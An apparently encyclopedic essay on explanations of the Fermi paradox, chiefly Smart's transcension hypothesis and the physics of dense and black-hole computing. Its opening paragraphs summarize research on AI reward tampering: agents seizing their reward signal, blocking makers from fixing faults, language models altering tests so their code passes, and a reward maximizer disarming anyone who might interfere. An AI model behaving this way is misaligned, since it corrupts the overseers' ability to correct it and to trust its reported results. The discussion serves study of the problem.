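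Ring and Orseau considered three other kinds of agent. The first tries to reach a goal, and the box can show it the goal already achieved. The second tries to predict its observations correctly, and Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the box makes them easier to predict. Only the third, which seeks new knowledge, won't consistently use the box. Hibbard cautions that these arguments aren't complete proofs. Still, they suggest that a curious civilization would resist wireheading better than one that wanted only to feel successful.

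Later researchers looked for designs that would make the box useless. Hibbard proposed having the agent judge success by its model of the world instead of by its observations, so that it would not count a faked victory as a success. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats reward as evidence about an unknown true goal. It separates the reward the agent should receive from the reward it observes, and represents tampering as a function that turns the first into the second. If the agent has rigged its sensor to always show 1, the reading would be the same whatever the true goal was, so it provides no evidence about that goal.

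Programmers have also built small working examples. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates an agent that can seize control of its own reward signal, which the paper calls "almost by definition" the rational thing for a reward maximizer to do. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) adapts a model of drug addiction to a common learning method and confirms in simulations the conditions under which a program develops addictive behavior. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how people train or correct its reward function, for example by stopping its makers from fixing a fault that gives it easy reward.

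Most cases seen outside such demonstrations are milder. In 2016, a program learning to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* circled endlessly to collect bonus items instead of finishing the course. It exploited a badly chosen score without interfering with the software that recorded it. By 2025, developers were reporting language models that altered the tests for their code instead of fixing the code, which comes closer to tampering. But none of these cases establishes that a program pursues reward for its own sake. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, and the result may be a habit, or a goal that has little to do with reward. Ring and Orseau's conclusions apply to agents that do maximize reward.

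### Why bliss may spread

Turchin and Denkenberger mention the possibility that an AI governing the world would wirehead itself and halt, along with all the robots it controlled. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to an article in The Conversation, thinks a wireheaded reward maximizer might instead devote all its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption" of its reward.

The difference depends largely on how much the agent cares about the future. Suppose it gets one unit of reward a year and has a yearly chance h of losing the supply forever. Its expected total is about 1/h. If h is one in a million, the total is a million units, and halving the risk adds another million. The agent would then have good reason to build defences, store energy, put copies of itself around other stars and disarm anyone who might interfere. If it discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, though,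 its total would be just under 100 units and halving the risk would add only about 0.005, so it may well leave its neighbours alone.

An agent that wants as much pleasure as possible to exist, no matter whose, has a more direct reason to expand. Hedonium is a term for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as it can. At 20 watts per mind, the light of one Sun-like star could power about 2 × 10^25 blissful minds, and a second such star would double the number. The agent would therefore have reason to keep expanding until it had used all the matter within reach. By contrast, an agent that wants to maximize average pleasure, or the pleasure of a fixed population, gains nothing from extra minds once the existing ones are as happy as possible. People could also create an expanding agent by mistake if they told a powerful AI to make everyone happy without specifying how, or how many people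 there should be.

Four cases cover the main possibilities. In passive bliss, people enjoy constant pleasure and no longer plan. In guarded bliss, they or their machines still plan in order to protect that pleasure. In expanding bliss, the goal is the largest total amount of pleasure. In virtual retreat without wireheading, people live in simulated worlds where pleasure still depends on what they do.

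| Case | Motive to change | Ability to change | Use for outside matter | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive bliss | Gone | Decays through neglect | None | Power failure, accident or almost any intruder |
| Guarded bliss | Gone, except to improve security | Kept for defence | Defences, energy stores and backups | A stronger rival or exhausted supplies |
| Expanding bliss | Gone, except to increase the total | Grows with expansion | As much as it can reach | A stronger rival or exhausted supplies |
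| Virtual retreat without wireheading | Can return through curiosity, boredom or bad news | Depends on the tools people keep | Power and spare parts, perhaps backups | A change of mind, a breakaway group or an intruder |

Wireheading has also been proposed as an answer to the Fermi paradox. At a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent suggested that civilizations collapse into meditative and drugged bliss. That could happen to one civilization, but it explains the silence only if every wireheaded civilization is passive, or at least guards itself without spreading far. One that tried to turn the Galaxy into hedonium would be as conspicuous as any other conqueror, and the passive ones would be unable to stop it.

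## The transcension hypothesis

Smart's transcension hypothesis is that the universe guides intelligent life towards black-hole-like conditions, much as a genome guides an embryo towards adulthood. Transcension would therefore depend much less on what minds enjoy than the retreats described so far, which anyone with different tastes could avoid.

Smart published a first version in 2002. Prisco (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, summarized it as the claim that soon after a civilization learns to contact others or expand, it learns to leave space-time for a more attractive environment, and leaves. The 2012 paper, *The transcension hypothesis*, gave a biological argument for why this should happen everywhere and some observations that could test it. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* reports that Smart listed his assumptions on his website in 2016. In 2021 he defended the idea against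 readers of Centauri Dreams. Other writers still use it. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, explains our failure to detect advanced civilizations by "unconstrained transcension".

Smart distinguishes transcension from virtual retreat. He told Universe Today that many people wrongly take him to mean that we will become godlike or "retreat into full virtuality". The civilizations he describes keep working on the physical world at ever smaller scales. But he also expects them to spend a growing share of their time simulating rather than acting, as adults do compared with children, so transcension and virtual retreat may differ in degree rather than in kind.

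### Evolution and development

Smart begins by distinguishing two kinds of change in living things. He uses "evolution" for change that is experimental and unpredictable, and "development" for change that is predictable and reaches the same stages each time. Identical twins raised apart go through childhood, puberty and old age on much the same schedule, even though their experiences and the fine wiring of their brains differ. Smart estimates that about 95 per cent of change is unpredictable and 5 per cent predictable, but considers the two equally important in the long run. He applies the same ratio to genes, brain cells, organizations and societies, though a single figure is unlikely to fit them all.

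Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal, who founded a research community on the subject in 2008, think both processes also operate in the universe as a whole. On this view, each civilization has its own art, history and incomplete science, but all pass through the same main stages: intelligence appears, builds machines that outlast biology, and moves into ever denser forms.

Smart also uses the analogy to argue that exceptions are rare. Many embryos die early, but development seldom fails at a late stage. Civilizations that stayed in ordinary space would be late failures. *The transcension hypothesis* allows for brief broadcasts and some engineering in small parts of a few galaxies, but attributes them to young civilizations that have not yet transcended.

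### Shrinking as a law of progress

According to Smart, the most complex things occupy ever smaller regions. Life covers a thin layer of one planet, brains are a tiny part of life, and computer chips are smaller than brains. He calls this trend STEM compression, meaning that each computation takes less space, time, energy and matter than it used to.

His best-known numerical evidence comes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who ranks systems by energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts and has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A 1.4-kilogram human brain using 20 watts has a value of about 14. Chaisson's values for plants and animals lie in between, and those for computer chips are far higher than the brain's. A 1.5-gram processor chip drawing 500 watts has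 a value of about 330,000.

The ranking changes if we count everything a chip needs to work. A server with eight large processors weighs about 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts, or 77 watts per kilogram, which is only five or six times the brain's score. A 150-kilogram car engine that delivers 100 kilowatts scores much higher than both, at about 670, though nobody thinks it is more complex than a brain.

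Chaisson's measure can even fall when computing improves. For a computer, it equals the number of operations per second per kilogram multiplied by the energy per operation, which is one of the things STEM compression is supposed to reduce. If engineers halve the energy per operation and change nothing else, the measure halves too. It has risen in chips because designers increased operations per second per kilogram faster than they cut the energy per operation. A civilization that used reversible computing to save nearly all of that energy could have a very low value.

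Smart also claims that machines can learn at least seven million times faster than brains, because they run at electronic rather than electrochemical speeds. Switching speeds do differ by about that much, since a transistor can switch billions of times a second and a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. But learning also depends on how quickly evidence becomes available, and a ten-year experiment would still take ten years with a faster computer.

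The Barrow scale describes the same inward progress as a series of skills. The physicist John Barrow proposed it in 1998 after observing that people had gained more from controlling small things than from controlling large ones. Universe Today lists the levels from objects of a civilization's own size down through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. We edit genes, routinely make new molecules and can position single atoms in a laboratory. We can also split nuclei, but we can't build machines out of their parts. The scale doesn't specify where a civilization lives, so one that mastered every level could still settle the Galaxy.

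Smart thinks it is reasonably possible that we could reach something like a black hole within a thousand years. He bases this partly on an estimate, which he attributes from memory to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, that 600 more years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would bring us to engineering at the Planck scale.

Krauss and his colleague Glenn Starkman had calculated that computing power could keep doubling every 18 months for at most 600 years. Those 400 doublings would increase it by a factor of about 10^120, exhausting all the computation possible with the energy a civilization could ever collect from the universe around it. Collecting that energy would require enormous expansion, so the figure is poor support for the idea that civilizations stay at home.

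A direct extrapolation gives a similar date but shows where the trend would break. If the width of a component halves every four years, it shrinks from 10 nanometres to the Planck length in about 360 years. But it reaches the width of an atom after 23 years, and nobody knows how to make a working component out of anything smaller.

### What black holes would offer

*The transcension hypothesis* calls black holes a likely "standard attractor" for higher intelligence because they appear useful for so many purposes. Some of these uses follow from well-tested physics, but not the ones most important to Smart's argument.

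| Proposed use | Established physics | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and learning | Signals cross a small computer quickly | Anyone could use a black hole as a computer and read the answers |
| Harvesting energy | Matter spiralling into a fast-spinning hole can release up to about 42 per cent of its mass as energy, against 0.7 per cent for hydrogen fusion | A civilization could make and feed its own hole |
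| Observing the Galaxy | Gravity bends light and can focus it like a lens | Tiny observers around an artificial hole could see everything worth seeing |
| Travelling forward in time | Clocks near a hole run slow compared with distant ones | A civilization could stay close enough for this to matter |
| Merging civilizations | Two holes that collide become one | Minds or knowledge survive the collision |
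| Reproducing universes | None | A hole gives birth to a new universe that inherits from the old one |

Forward time travel is real but very hard. Outside a black hole that doesn't spin, a clock held still at radius r runs at √(1 − r_s/r) times the rate of a distant clock, where r_s is the radius of the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. For a black hole of ten solar masses, r_s is about 30 kilometres. To let a million years pass outside for each year on board, a civilization would have to hover about six centimetres above the horizon, against a pull more than 10^17 times as strong as gravity on Earth. In the closest stable orbit, where it would need no thrust, its clocks would slow by a factor of only 1.4.

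Smart goes further and says that someone at the horizon would experience an instantaneous merger with all the other black holes bound by gravity in their own and neighbouring galaxies. Under relativity, an ordinary traveller wouldn't experience this. Someone falling freely through the horizon crosses it in a finite time by their own watch and receives light from only a limited stretch of the outside future. Most of the black holes wouldn't merge either, because over about 10^20 years close encounters should throw most of a galaxy's dead stars into intergalactic space, and only a minority should fall into the central hole. Cosmic expansion will also permanently separate us from distant groups of galaxies, so a meeting of every civilization in the universe would need a shortcut such as a wormhole, which Smart presents only as a possibility.

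The merger also supports Smart's explanation of why civilizations don't send messages. Neighbours are so far apart, and transcend so soon, that a reply would usually arrive too late. Civilizations could still send one-way messages and probes, but Smart thinks these would make the recipients more like the sender, leaving the civilizations with less to learn from one another when they later met. He says that after sending out probes, "We'd meet clones of ourselves on the other side." Advanced civilizations might therefore consider contact unethical and leave younger ones alone, an idea known in the Fermi literature as the zoo hypothesis.

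One-way messages don't always make people more alike. Euclid's later readers could not correspond with him, but they invented kinds of geometry that he never described. Even if Smart is right about the loss of diversity, a civilization would have this reason to keep quiet only if it expected the merger.

### Does the universe have parents?

Embryos develop reliably because, over many generations, parents whose genes built working bodies left more offspring, and those offspring inherited the genes. For the universe to develop in the same sense, universes would have to reproduce, their offspring would have to resemble them, and the number of offspring would have to depend on what happens inside each universe.

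The physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection would provide all three. He proposed that each black hole produces a new universe with slightly different physical constants. Universes whose constants favour black holes would have more offspring, so most universes should end up with such constants. Smolin predicted from this that neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars, would collapse into black holes above a fairly low mass, which he first put at about 1.6 times the Sun's. Astronomers have since measured several at around twice the Sun's mass, which counts against the original prediction. There is no evidence that black holes produce universes.

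Smolin's process needs no intelligence, as Smart acknowledges, but Vidal and others give intelligence a role by suggesting that civilizations make new universes deliberately. If selection favors universes that produce more black holes, though, it should also favor civilizations that expand. The Milky Way contains something like a hundred million black holes left by dead stars. A civilization that turned its own planet into a black hole would increase that total by a hundred-millionth, while one that spread across the Galaxy and converted other planets too could add billions. Smart's version therefore needs a conjecture beyond Smolin's, that the quality of new universes matters more than their number, perhaps because a merged group of diverse minds makes better ones.

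Much change would be predictable even without selection among universes. *The transcension hypothesis* gives the example of two stars of the same type, which go through the same stages because gravity and nuclear physics work the same way in both. But stars lack the inherited mechanisms for correcting errors that make late failures rare in organisms. If civilizations resemble stars more than embryos, the claim that exceptions are rare loses its support.

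A reader at Centauri Dreams suspected survivorship bias, meaning that adults look stable because the defective embryos have already died. Smart replied that he was instead describing how an individual's chance of further survival improves up to maturity, and that he thought this happens mainly because a mature body's own regulation stabilizes it. That is a fair reply about animals, but to apply it to civilizations we would need the life histories of many of them, and we don't have even one complete example.

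Cancer complicates the biological comparison. It is a failure of development in which cells resume growing and spread, and it is common in adults. A civilization that resumed expanding in this way would find the visible universe still "there for the taking", as a commenter on the forum LessWrong puts it in *An optimistic solution to the Fermi paradox*.

### Smaller machines, larger civilizations

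Whether complexity has been moving inward depends on where we draw the boundary of a complex system. A phone is smaller and far more capable than a 1940s computer. But the system that makes phones includes mines, chip factories, ships and power stations on several continents, and it is hard to call that system simpler than the phone. Another Centauri Dreams reader called Smart's reasoning almost circular, because density forces whatever is packed together to become complex, and Smart then counts the dense places as the complex ones. The reader pointed out that people had also spread to the farthest corners of the planet, and that the outlying places often overtook the old centres.

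Smart agreed with most of this. He wrote that civilizations alternate between spreading out and packing together, and that overcentralized places such as Rome lose their lead to others. But he still thought the overall trend was toward greater density. Two thirds of Americans live on 3 per cent of the country's land, and he estimated that the world's digital data was growing by about 55 per cent a year.

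Both figures are compatible with expansion. People can crowd into cities because farms, reservoirs and power lines cover so much land elsewhere. Farming alone takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. Each computing operation uses a tiny fraction of the energy it once did, but total consumption has grown because computing became so cheap that people found vastly more uses for it. The ENIAC of 1945 drew about 150 kilowatts, and the world's data centres now draw tens of gigawatts. Miniaturization also makes probes easier to launch.

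Smart has a better argument about exploration. If a civilization can shrink its technology faster than it can cross the Galaxy, it may build a black-hole telescope long before its probes report back, and learn more by looking than by travelling. He also expects minds that can simulate the outside universe to grow bored with it. But telescopes can't collect samples or move matter, and a civilization could build one while its probes were on their way. A civilization bored with space would lose its scientific motive for expansion but would still need backups and resources.

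A third reader asked why minds limited by the speed of light shouldn't spread out and slow down. Smart answered that this would reverse billions of years of densification, but that it "might happen, as our only option" if black holes don't provide time travel or a network of wormholes. His prediction therefore depends on time travel or wormholes, the least certain physics in his argument.

Some civilizations might stay compact for more ordinary reasons. According to Universe Today, Ćirković argued in 2008 that advanced societies may prefer to make better use of their own planetary system, like a city-state, instead of building an empire. This explanation doesn't depend on black holes or on our universe descending from earlier ones, but not every society would necessarily make the same choice.

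### Looking for planets that disappear

To his credit, Smart proposes tests. *The transcension hypothesis* predicts that radar, radio and television leakage will stop "without exception" as each civilization approaches transcension, and that visible evidence of its planet and atmosphere will later disappear too. Civilizations should have appeared earlier in the inner part of the galactic habitable zone, the region where stars can have life-bearing planets, so astronomers should find a ring there with far fewer living planets than elsewhere.

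The radio test has hardly begun, because nobody has detected leakage from any other planet. Ordinary broadcasts are extremely faint at interstellar distances. A one-megawatt television transmitter 100 light-years away would deliver about 7 × 10^-28 watts to a dish 100 metres wide. The receiver's own noise, at 20 kelvin in a channel one hertz wide, would be about 400,000 times stronger, so astronomers would have to average the signal for some 5,000 years to bring it level with the noise. Powerful radar beams carry much further, but each one sweeps past a given star only briefly, so if a signal fails to reappear, the transmitter may be pointing elsewhere.

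Even a signal that definitely stopped would have a more ordinary explanation than transcension. The astronomer Abraham Loeb told Universe Today that Earth has become quieter in recent decades because fibre and cable replaced some broadcasting and the Cold War's most powerful missile-warning radars stopped scanning the sky.

In 2021, Smart predicted that space telescopes would see Earth-like planets "winking out" within a few decades. This is very unlikely even if his hypothesis is true. If every Earth-like planet produces a civilization that transcends once in five billion years, astronomers would have to watch about 170 million such planets to expect one disappearance in 30 years. By late 2025, they had confirmed only about 6,000 planets of all kinds, few of which resemble Earth.

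A census of the inner Galaxy would be more practical, since it would count all the disappearances that had already happened. But most known planets are within a few thousand light-years of us, and the centre of the Galaxy is about 26,000 light-years away. Astronomers haven't confirmed signs of life on any exoplanet, so they can't yet compare how common living planets are near us and in the inner Galaxy. If they found fewer towards the centre, they would still have to rule out the effects of more frequent supernovae and close encounters between stars.

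Gravitational microlensing, in which a planet's gravity briefly brightens a more distant star, can already find planets far towards the galactic centre. It measures their mass but cannot show whether they host life. It also could not detect a transcension, because a planet crushed into a black hole keeps its gravity. If Earth became a black hole less than two centimetres across, it would bend starlight almost exactly as it does now.

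Vidal suggests looking at compact objects that draw gas from a companion star, in case some are civilizations feeding on the star. Ordinary physics explains such systems well, so an observer would need to find something odd about the gas flow, such as signs that someone was regulating it.

The preserved gravity suggests a more telling observation. If a planet stopped dimming its star on each pass but the star kept wobbling exactly as before, the planet's mass would still be there, possibly in a much smaller body. Astronomers would first have to rule out a slight change in the orbit's tilt, which can also end the dimming, but they have no ordinary explanation for a planet that shrinks.

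## Whether physics favours small, dense computers

Shrinking a computer of fixed mass improves only the time its parts need to exchange signals. Its maximum speed stays the same, and its memory and ability to lose heat generally get worse. These limits weaken one reason civilizations might move into ever denser machines, which is that such machines would compute better. That reason doesn't depend on Smart's belief that the universe develops like an embryo.

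### Speed depends on energy

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a limit on how fast any quantum system can change. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time πħ/(2E) to reach a state that a measurement can always distinguish from the original, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

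*Spacetime foam* (2008) includes a short proof of the minimum time a quantum state needs to become fully distinct from its starting state. The state combines parts with definite energies Eₙ in proportions pₙ, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The states at times zero and t are fully distinct only when the sums of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ) are both zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the parts, with both sums at zero, gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, where E is the average energy, so t must be at least πħ/2E.

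Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, whatever its volume. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies this limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. It wouldn't have to use up that energy, because a reversible machine can return the energy to a store after each step. Dividing the energy equally among N logic gates would make each one N times slower than a single gate using all of it, so the total rate would stay the same.

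Ordinary computers are far slower because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms and unavailable for computing. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each of about 10^25 nuclei could still perform 10^40 operations a second.

Energy alone may not limit how fast a computer can run. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum computers whose clock speed can grow without limit relative to their energy. He spreads the machine's state over many consecutive steps of the program, so that it passes through only about three fully distinct states however long the program is. He concludes that a true speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. His basic design needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so a long program requires a large machine.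 *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* instead proposes a gravitational effect that would make Lloyd's limit a thousand times stricter for parallel computing and a billion times stricter for serial computing, in which each step has to wait for the last. By a similar calculation, a one-kilogram black hole could perform about 10^47 operations a second, so even the densest possible computer would face the same limitations as the laptop.

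### Squeezing a kilogram into a black hole

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system of energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a litre, this comes to about 10^42 bits. Lloyd's laptop can hold at most 2 × 10^31 bits, which it reaches when all its matter has turned into radiation at about 590 million kelvin.

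Physicists disagree about what the Bekenstein bound applies to. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, points out that quantum fields extend through all of space, so the radius of a complete system is hard to define, and several reasonable definitions allow counterexamples. In *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008), Horacio Casini proved a version that compares the state of a region with empty space, but *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) argues that this version doesn't fully capture Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by size and energy. The dispute matters little here because, with Page's preferred definitions, his counterexamples occur when 2πER/ħc is below about 0.0001, and for the laptop it is about 10^42.

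If the laptop is compressed without losing energy, its memory shrinks in proportion to R^(3/4), where R is its radius, as long as it behaves like hot radiation. Making it 10,000 times narrower leaves it with a thousandth of its memory, but signals cross it in a ten-thousandth of the time. In the one-litre laptop, each bit can flip about ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine, so it suits problems that split into many independent parts. A smaller laptop can do more serial work.

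The laptop can be compressed until its radius reaches 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, when it becomes a black hole. At that size, a signal takes about as long to travel around the horizon as a bit takes to flip, so every bit is in effect connected to every other.

| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits | Time for a signal to cross | Time to flip a bit | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
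| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10^40 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^-10 s | 10^-15 s | Depends on maintenance |
| Radiation, one litre | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^-10 s | 4 × 10^-20 s | Depends on containment |
| Black hole | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^-35 s | 7 × 10^-35 s | About 10^-19 s |

The lifetime is so short because black holes lose mass through Hawking radiation, and the smallest ones lose it fastest. Lloyd calculates that the one-kilogram black hole could perform about 10^32 operations before it vanished. A kilogram of ordinary matter computing at his limit would perform as many in ten nanoseconds and could then continue computing.

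A black hole's lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass, M³, and its operations per second to M, so the number of operations over its lifetime rises as M⁴. But each bit takes longer to flip in a heavier hole, because the flip time rises with the hole's radius. If a civilization turned the Earth into a black hole, each bit would flip about three billion times a second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary processor. In a hole with the mass of the Sun, each bit would flip only about ten thousand times a second.

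This gives Smart's hypothesis some support. A civilization that wants minds whose parts work closely together, or needs to solve problems it can't divide, has a reason to pack its computers tightly. It still has no reason to leave the rest of the Galaxy unused. Two kilograms can perform twice as many operations as one, whether they are together or a light-year apart, and a black hole used as a computer can do more per kilogram as its mass increases.

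### Heat needs a surface

Lloyd's laptop would have a serious heating problem even if it computed reversibly, because it would still have to get rid of its errors. He estimates it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. At that rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through a one-litre box, which is slightly more than the Sun's output.

The same difficulty applies to a less extreme computer. If a spherical computer of radius R uses power P and loses all its heat by radiation, then P = 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is a constant and T is its surface temperature. At constant power, the temperature rises in proportion to 1/√R as the computer shrinks. By Landauer's principle, the computer can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits each second, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and this limit falls in proportion to √R. With the same power, a computer a hundredth as wide would be ten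 times as hot and could erase only a tenth as many bits each second.

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, used this against the earlier idea of a solid computer the size of Jupiter. He wrote that it couldn't use all of a star's power without melting, and would waste much of its energy pumping coolant. If it did take in the Sun's whole output, its surface would have to be about 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the Sun's.

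A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, preferred a computer made of such shells, nested around the star like Russian dolls. The inner shells compute with starlight and give off heat, and each shell farther out runs on the waste heat of its hotter neighbour. According to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), a single structure at about 290 kelvin that captured 90 per cent of the Sun's light could erase at most about 10^47 bits a second. This is less than the laptop's 5 × 10^50 operations because the 2023 figure is for erasures, which use up energy, whereas Lloyd counts reversible steps, which don't have to.

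*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds little or no advantage in nesting the shells for computing, and a simple entropy budget helps to explain why. Starlight of power L reaches the computer with an entropy of roughly L/T_star per second, and the heat leaves the outermost shell with roughly L/T_out per second. The difference is the most waste entropy the civilization can get rid of per second. It depends on the temperature of the outermost shell, not on how many others are inside it, so a single ideal shell at that temperature could do the same work.

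A larger, colder shell computes more, but with steeply diminishing returns, as *Dyson Spheres* (2020) also notes. To radiate at 29 kelvin instead of 290, a shell must be 100 times as wide, which takes 10,000 times the area and allows only ten times as many erasures. With the same material, a civilization could put 290-kelvin shells around 10,000 stars and erase a thousand times as many bits as the one cold shell could. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* accordingly concludes that very small, hot spheres generally make the best use of mass. This is a real argument for compact machines, but it also favours building them around as many stars as a civilization can reach.

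### Moving to the cold edge of the Galaxy

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury gave a different reason for civilizations to stay compact. They assumed that advanced civilizations come to care mainly about processing information, and reasoned that they would migrate towards the outer Galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their computers. If so, astronomers who search for signals from nearby Sun-like stars have been looking in the wrong place.

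Moving to the edge of the Galaxy would bring a computer only a modest thermal gain. A black object far from any star in our part of the Galaxy would settle at roughly 3.5 kelvin, warmed by starlight and the microwave background. At the edge it could get no colder than the background, 2.7 kelvin, which would reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit by at most about a quarter. Only a computer whose own heat doesn't keep it above these temperatures would benefit. For a computer running at 290 kelvin, the surrounding starlight makes almost no difference, and building a slightly larger radiator would be much easier than moving.

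The journey also weakens the idea that compact civilizations stay where they are. The edge of the Galaxy's disc is more than 20,000 light-years from the Sun, and a civilization that could move its computers that far could leave probes along the way. The migration therefore explains the silence only if every migrating civilization decides to leave the inner Galaxy's matter unused.

### Many small holes

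Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, expect any sufficiently long-lived civilization to use black holes for computing. Their main reason is that a black hole can store more quantum information than any other object of the same size. Any object of that size built to store more would collapse into a black hole.

Dvali and Osmanov estimate, however, that reading the information stored in a black hole takes about as long as the hole takes to lose half its mass, a time proportional to the cube of its mass. If a civilization merged n equal holes, the resulting hole would store n² times as much as one original hole, compared with n times for the separate holes together, but reading it would take n³ times as long. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect civilizations to use many microscopic holes.

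For a reading time of one second, each hole would have a mass of about 1,200 tonnes and be far smaller than a proton. Making one would take about 10^23 joules, as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth in a week. Finding that energy might be easier than building the machinery, because ordinary matter resists such compression. The builders would probably have to smash particles together at enormous energies within a tiny region.

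Some civilizations might not want to use a black hole as a computer. A 1,200-tonne hole would store about 5 × 10^28 bits, about 200 times fewer per kilogram than ordinary matter with one bit on each nucleus, though it would be smaller and its internal operations would be faster. It would also evaporate as its owners read it, so they would need another hole for the next calculation, though they might recapture some of the energy.

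Nobody knows whether such a hole could run a program. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) explain that the programmer would encode the input in the matter that forms the hole, let the hole process it, and look for the answer in the Hawking radiation. Errors produce extra information, which the hole has to store while it computes. A hole of mass M can perform on the order of (M/m_P)⁴ operations in its life, where m_P is the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^-8 kilograms, but can store only about (M/m_P)² bits. It therefore has to make fewer than about one error in (M/m_P)² operations, or one in 3 × 10^27 for a 1,200-tonne hole. Reilly and Lloyd call error correction apparently intractable even for very small holes, and find it hard to imagine how anyone could program one or decode the result.

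If some civilizations do build black-hole computers, the computers should be easy to notice. Hawking radiation contains every kind of particle light enough for the hole to emit, whatever its builders are made of. A hole with a one-second reading time would emit neutrinos with a typical energy of about 48 teraelectronvolts, several times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, and almost no shield would stop them. No known natural process makes holes this small today, and any left over from the early universe would have evaporated long ago.

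IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, can already detect neutrinos of this energy. Dvali and Osmanov calculate that 42,000 civilizations in our Galaxy, each spending the full power of a star on such holes, would produce as many neutrinos as IceCube observes, and that IceCube could not detect fewer than about 2,500 such civilizations. The data are therefore compatible with any number from none to thousands. Astronomers have traced some high-energy neutrinos to natural sources such as active galaxies, so a convincing detection would need the distinctive spread of energies that Hawking radiation should have, as well as a large number of neutrinos.

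### Past the horizon

A civilization could make and read black holes from a safe distance and stop if it changed its mind, but it could not leave a black hole once inside. Just inside the horizon, even light aimed outwards moves inwards, and nothing can overtake light, so no rocket, message or rescue party could get out. The other inward turns last only if people stay contented or lose their tools, but a civilization that crossed a horizon could not return even if it kept every tool and regretted the decision at once. As far as known physics goes, being inside a black hole is an absorbing state in the strict sense.

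According to general relativity, a traveller who enters a black hole that doesn't spin reaches the centre within πGM/c³ of their own time, where M is the hole's mass. At the centre, the theory predicts unlimited density and breaks down. For the hole at the centre of the Milky Way, about 4.3 million times as massive as the Sun, the limit is 66 seconds. Real holes spin, and nobody is sure what their interiors are like, but a civilization hoping for a long future inside one would be relying on undiscovered physics.

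Information about such a civilization might survive even though its members couldn't get out. In Stephen Hawking's original calculation, a black hole's radiation looked random, which implied that the details of whatever fell in would disappear with the hole. But quantum theory requires that an isolated system never lose information. *The Essence of Quantum Theory for Computers* (2014) describes a proposed solution in which a falling object's information passes to a region near the horizon and then into the radiation. Many physicists now expect the information to come out, but no experiment has tested this. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, so at present it absorbs more energy from the sky than it emits.

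According to Reilly and Lloyd, a black hole's radiation looks completely random for the first half of the hole's life, and only after that could measurements on all the radiation begin to reveal what fell in. A hole with the mass of the Sun lasts about 2 × 10^67 years. Decoding its radiation would require complete knowledge of how the hole scrambles information, and perhaps an impossibly long computation. A civilization of uploaded minds might in principle run again from the recovered data, but only if someone outside collected the radiation, decoded it and chose to restart them.

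## The case for sleeping until the universe cools

A civilization could cool its computers far more by waiting than by moving to the edge of the Galaxy, because the expansion of the universe keeps cooling the microwave background. Sandberg and colleagues base their case for aestivation on this.

In the aestivation hypothesis, civilizations expand before they sleep, because those that start early can reach the most matter. Armstrong and Sandberg had already calculated that one planetary system holds enough resources to send colonizing machines to nearly every other system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. A civilization that started late would find many of those systems taken and others out of reach.

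### Six assumptions

| Assumption | What it does in the argument | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Some civilizations matured long before ours | Gives them time to claim a large region before anyone else evolves there | There is nobody older whose absence needs explaining |
| They can expand over large volumes | Puts us inside or near their territory | Distance keeps civilizations apart, which would itself explain the silence |
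| They have solved their coordination problems | Stops members from spending the stored energy early | Some factions stay active, and astronomers might see them |
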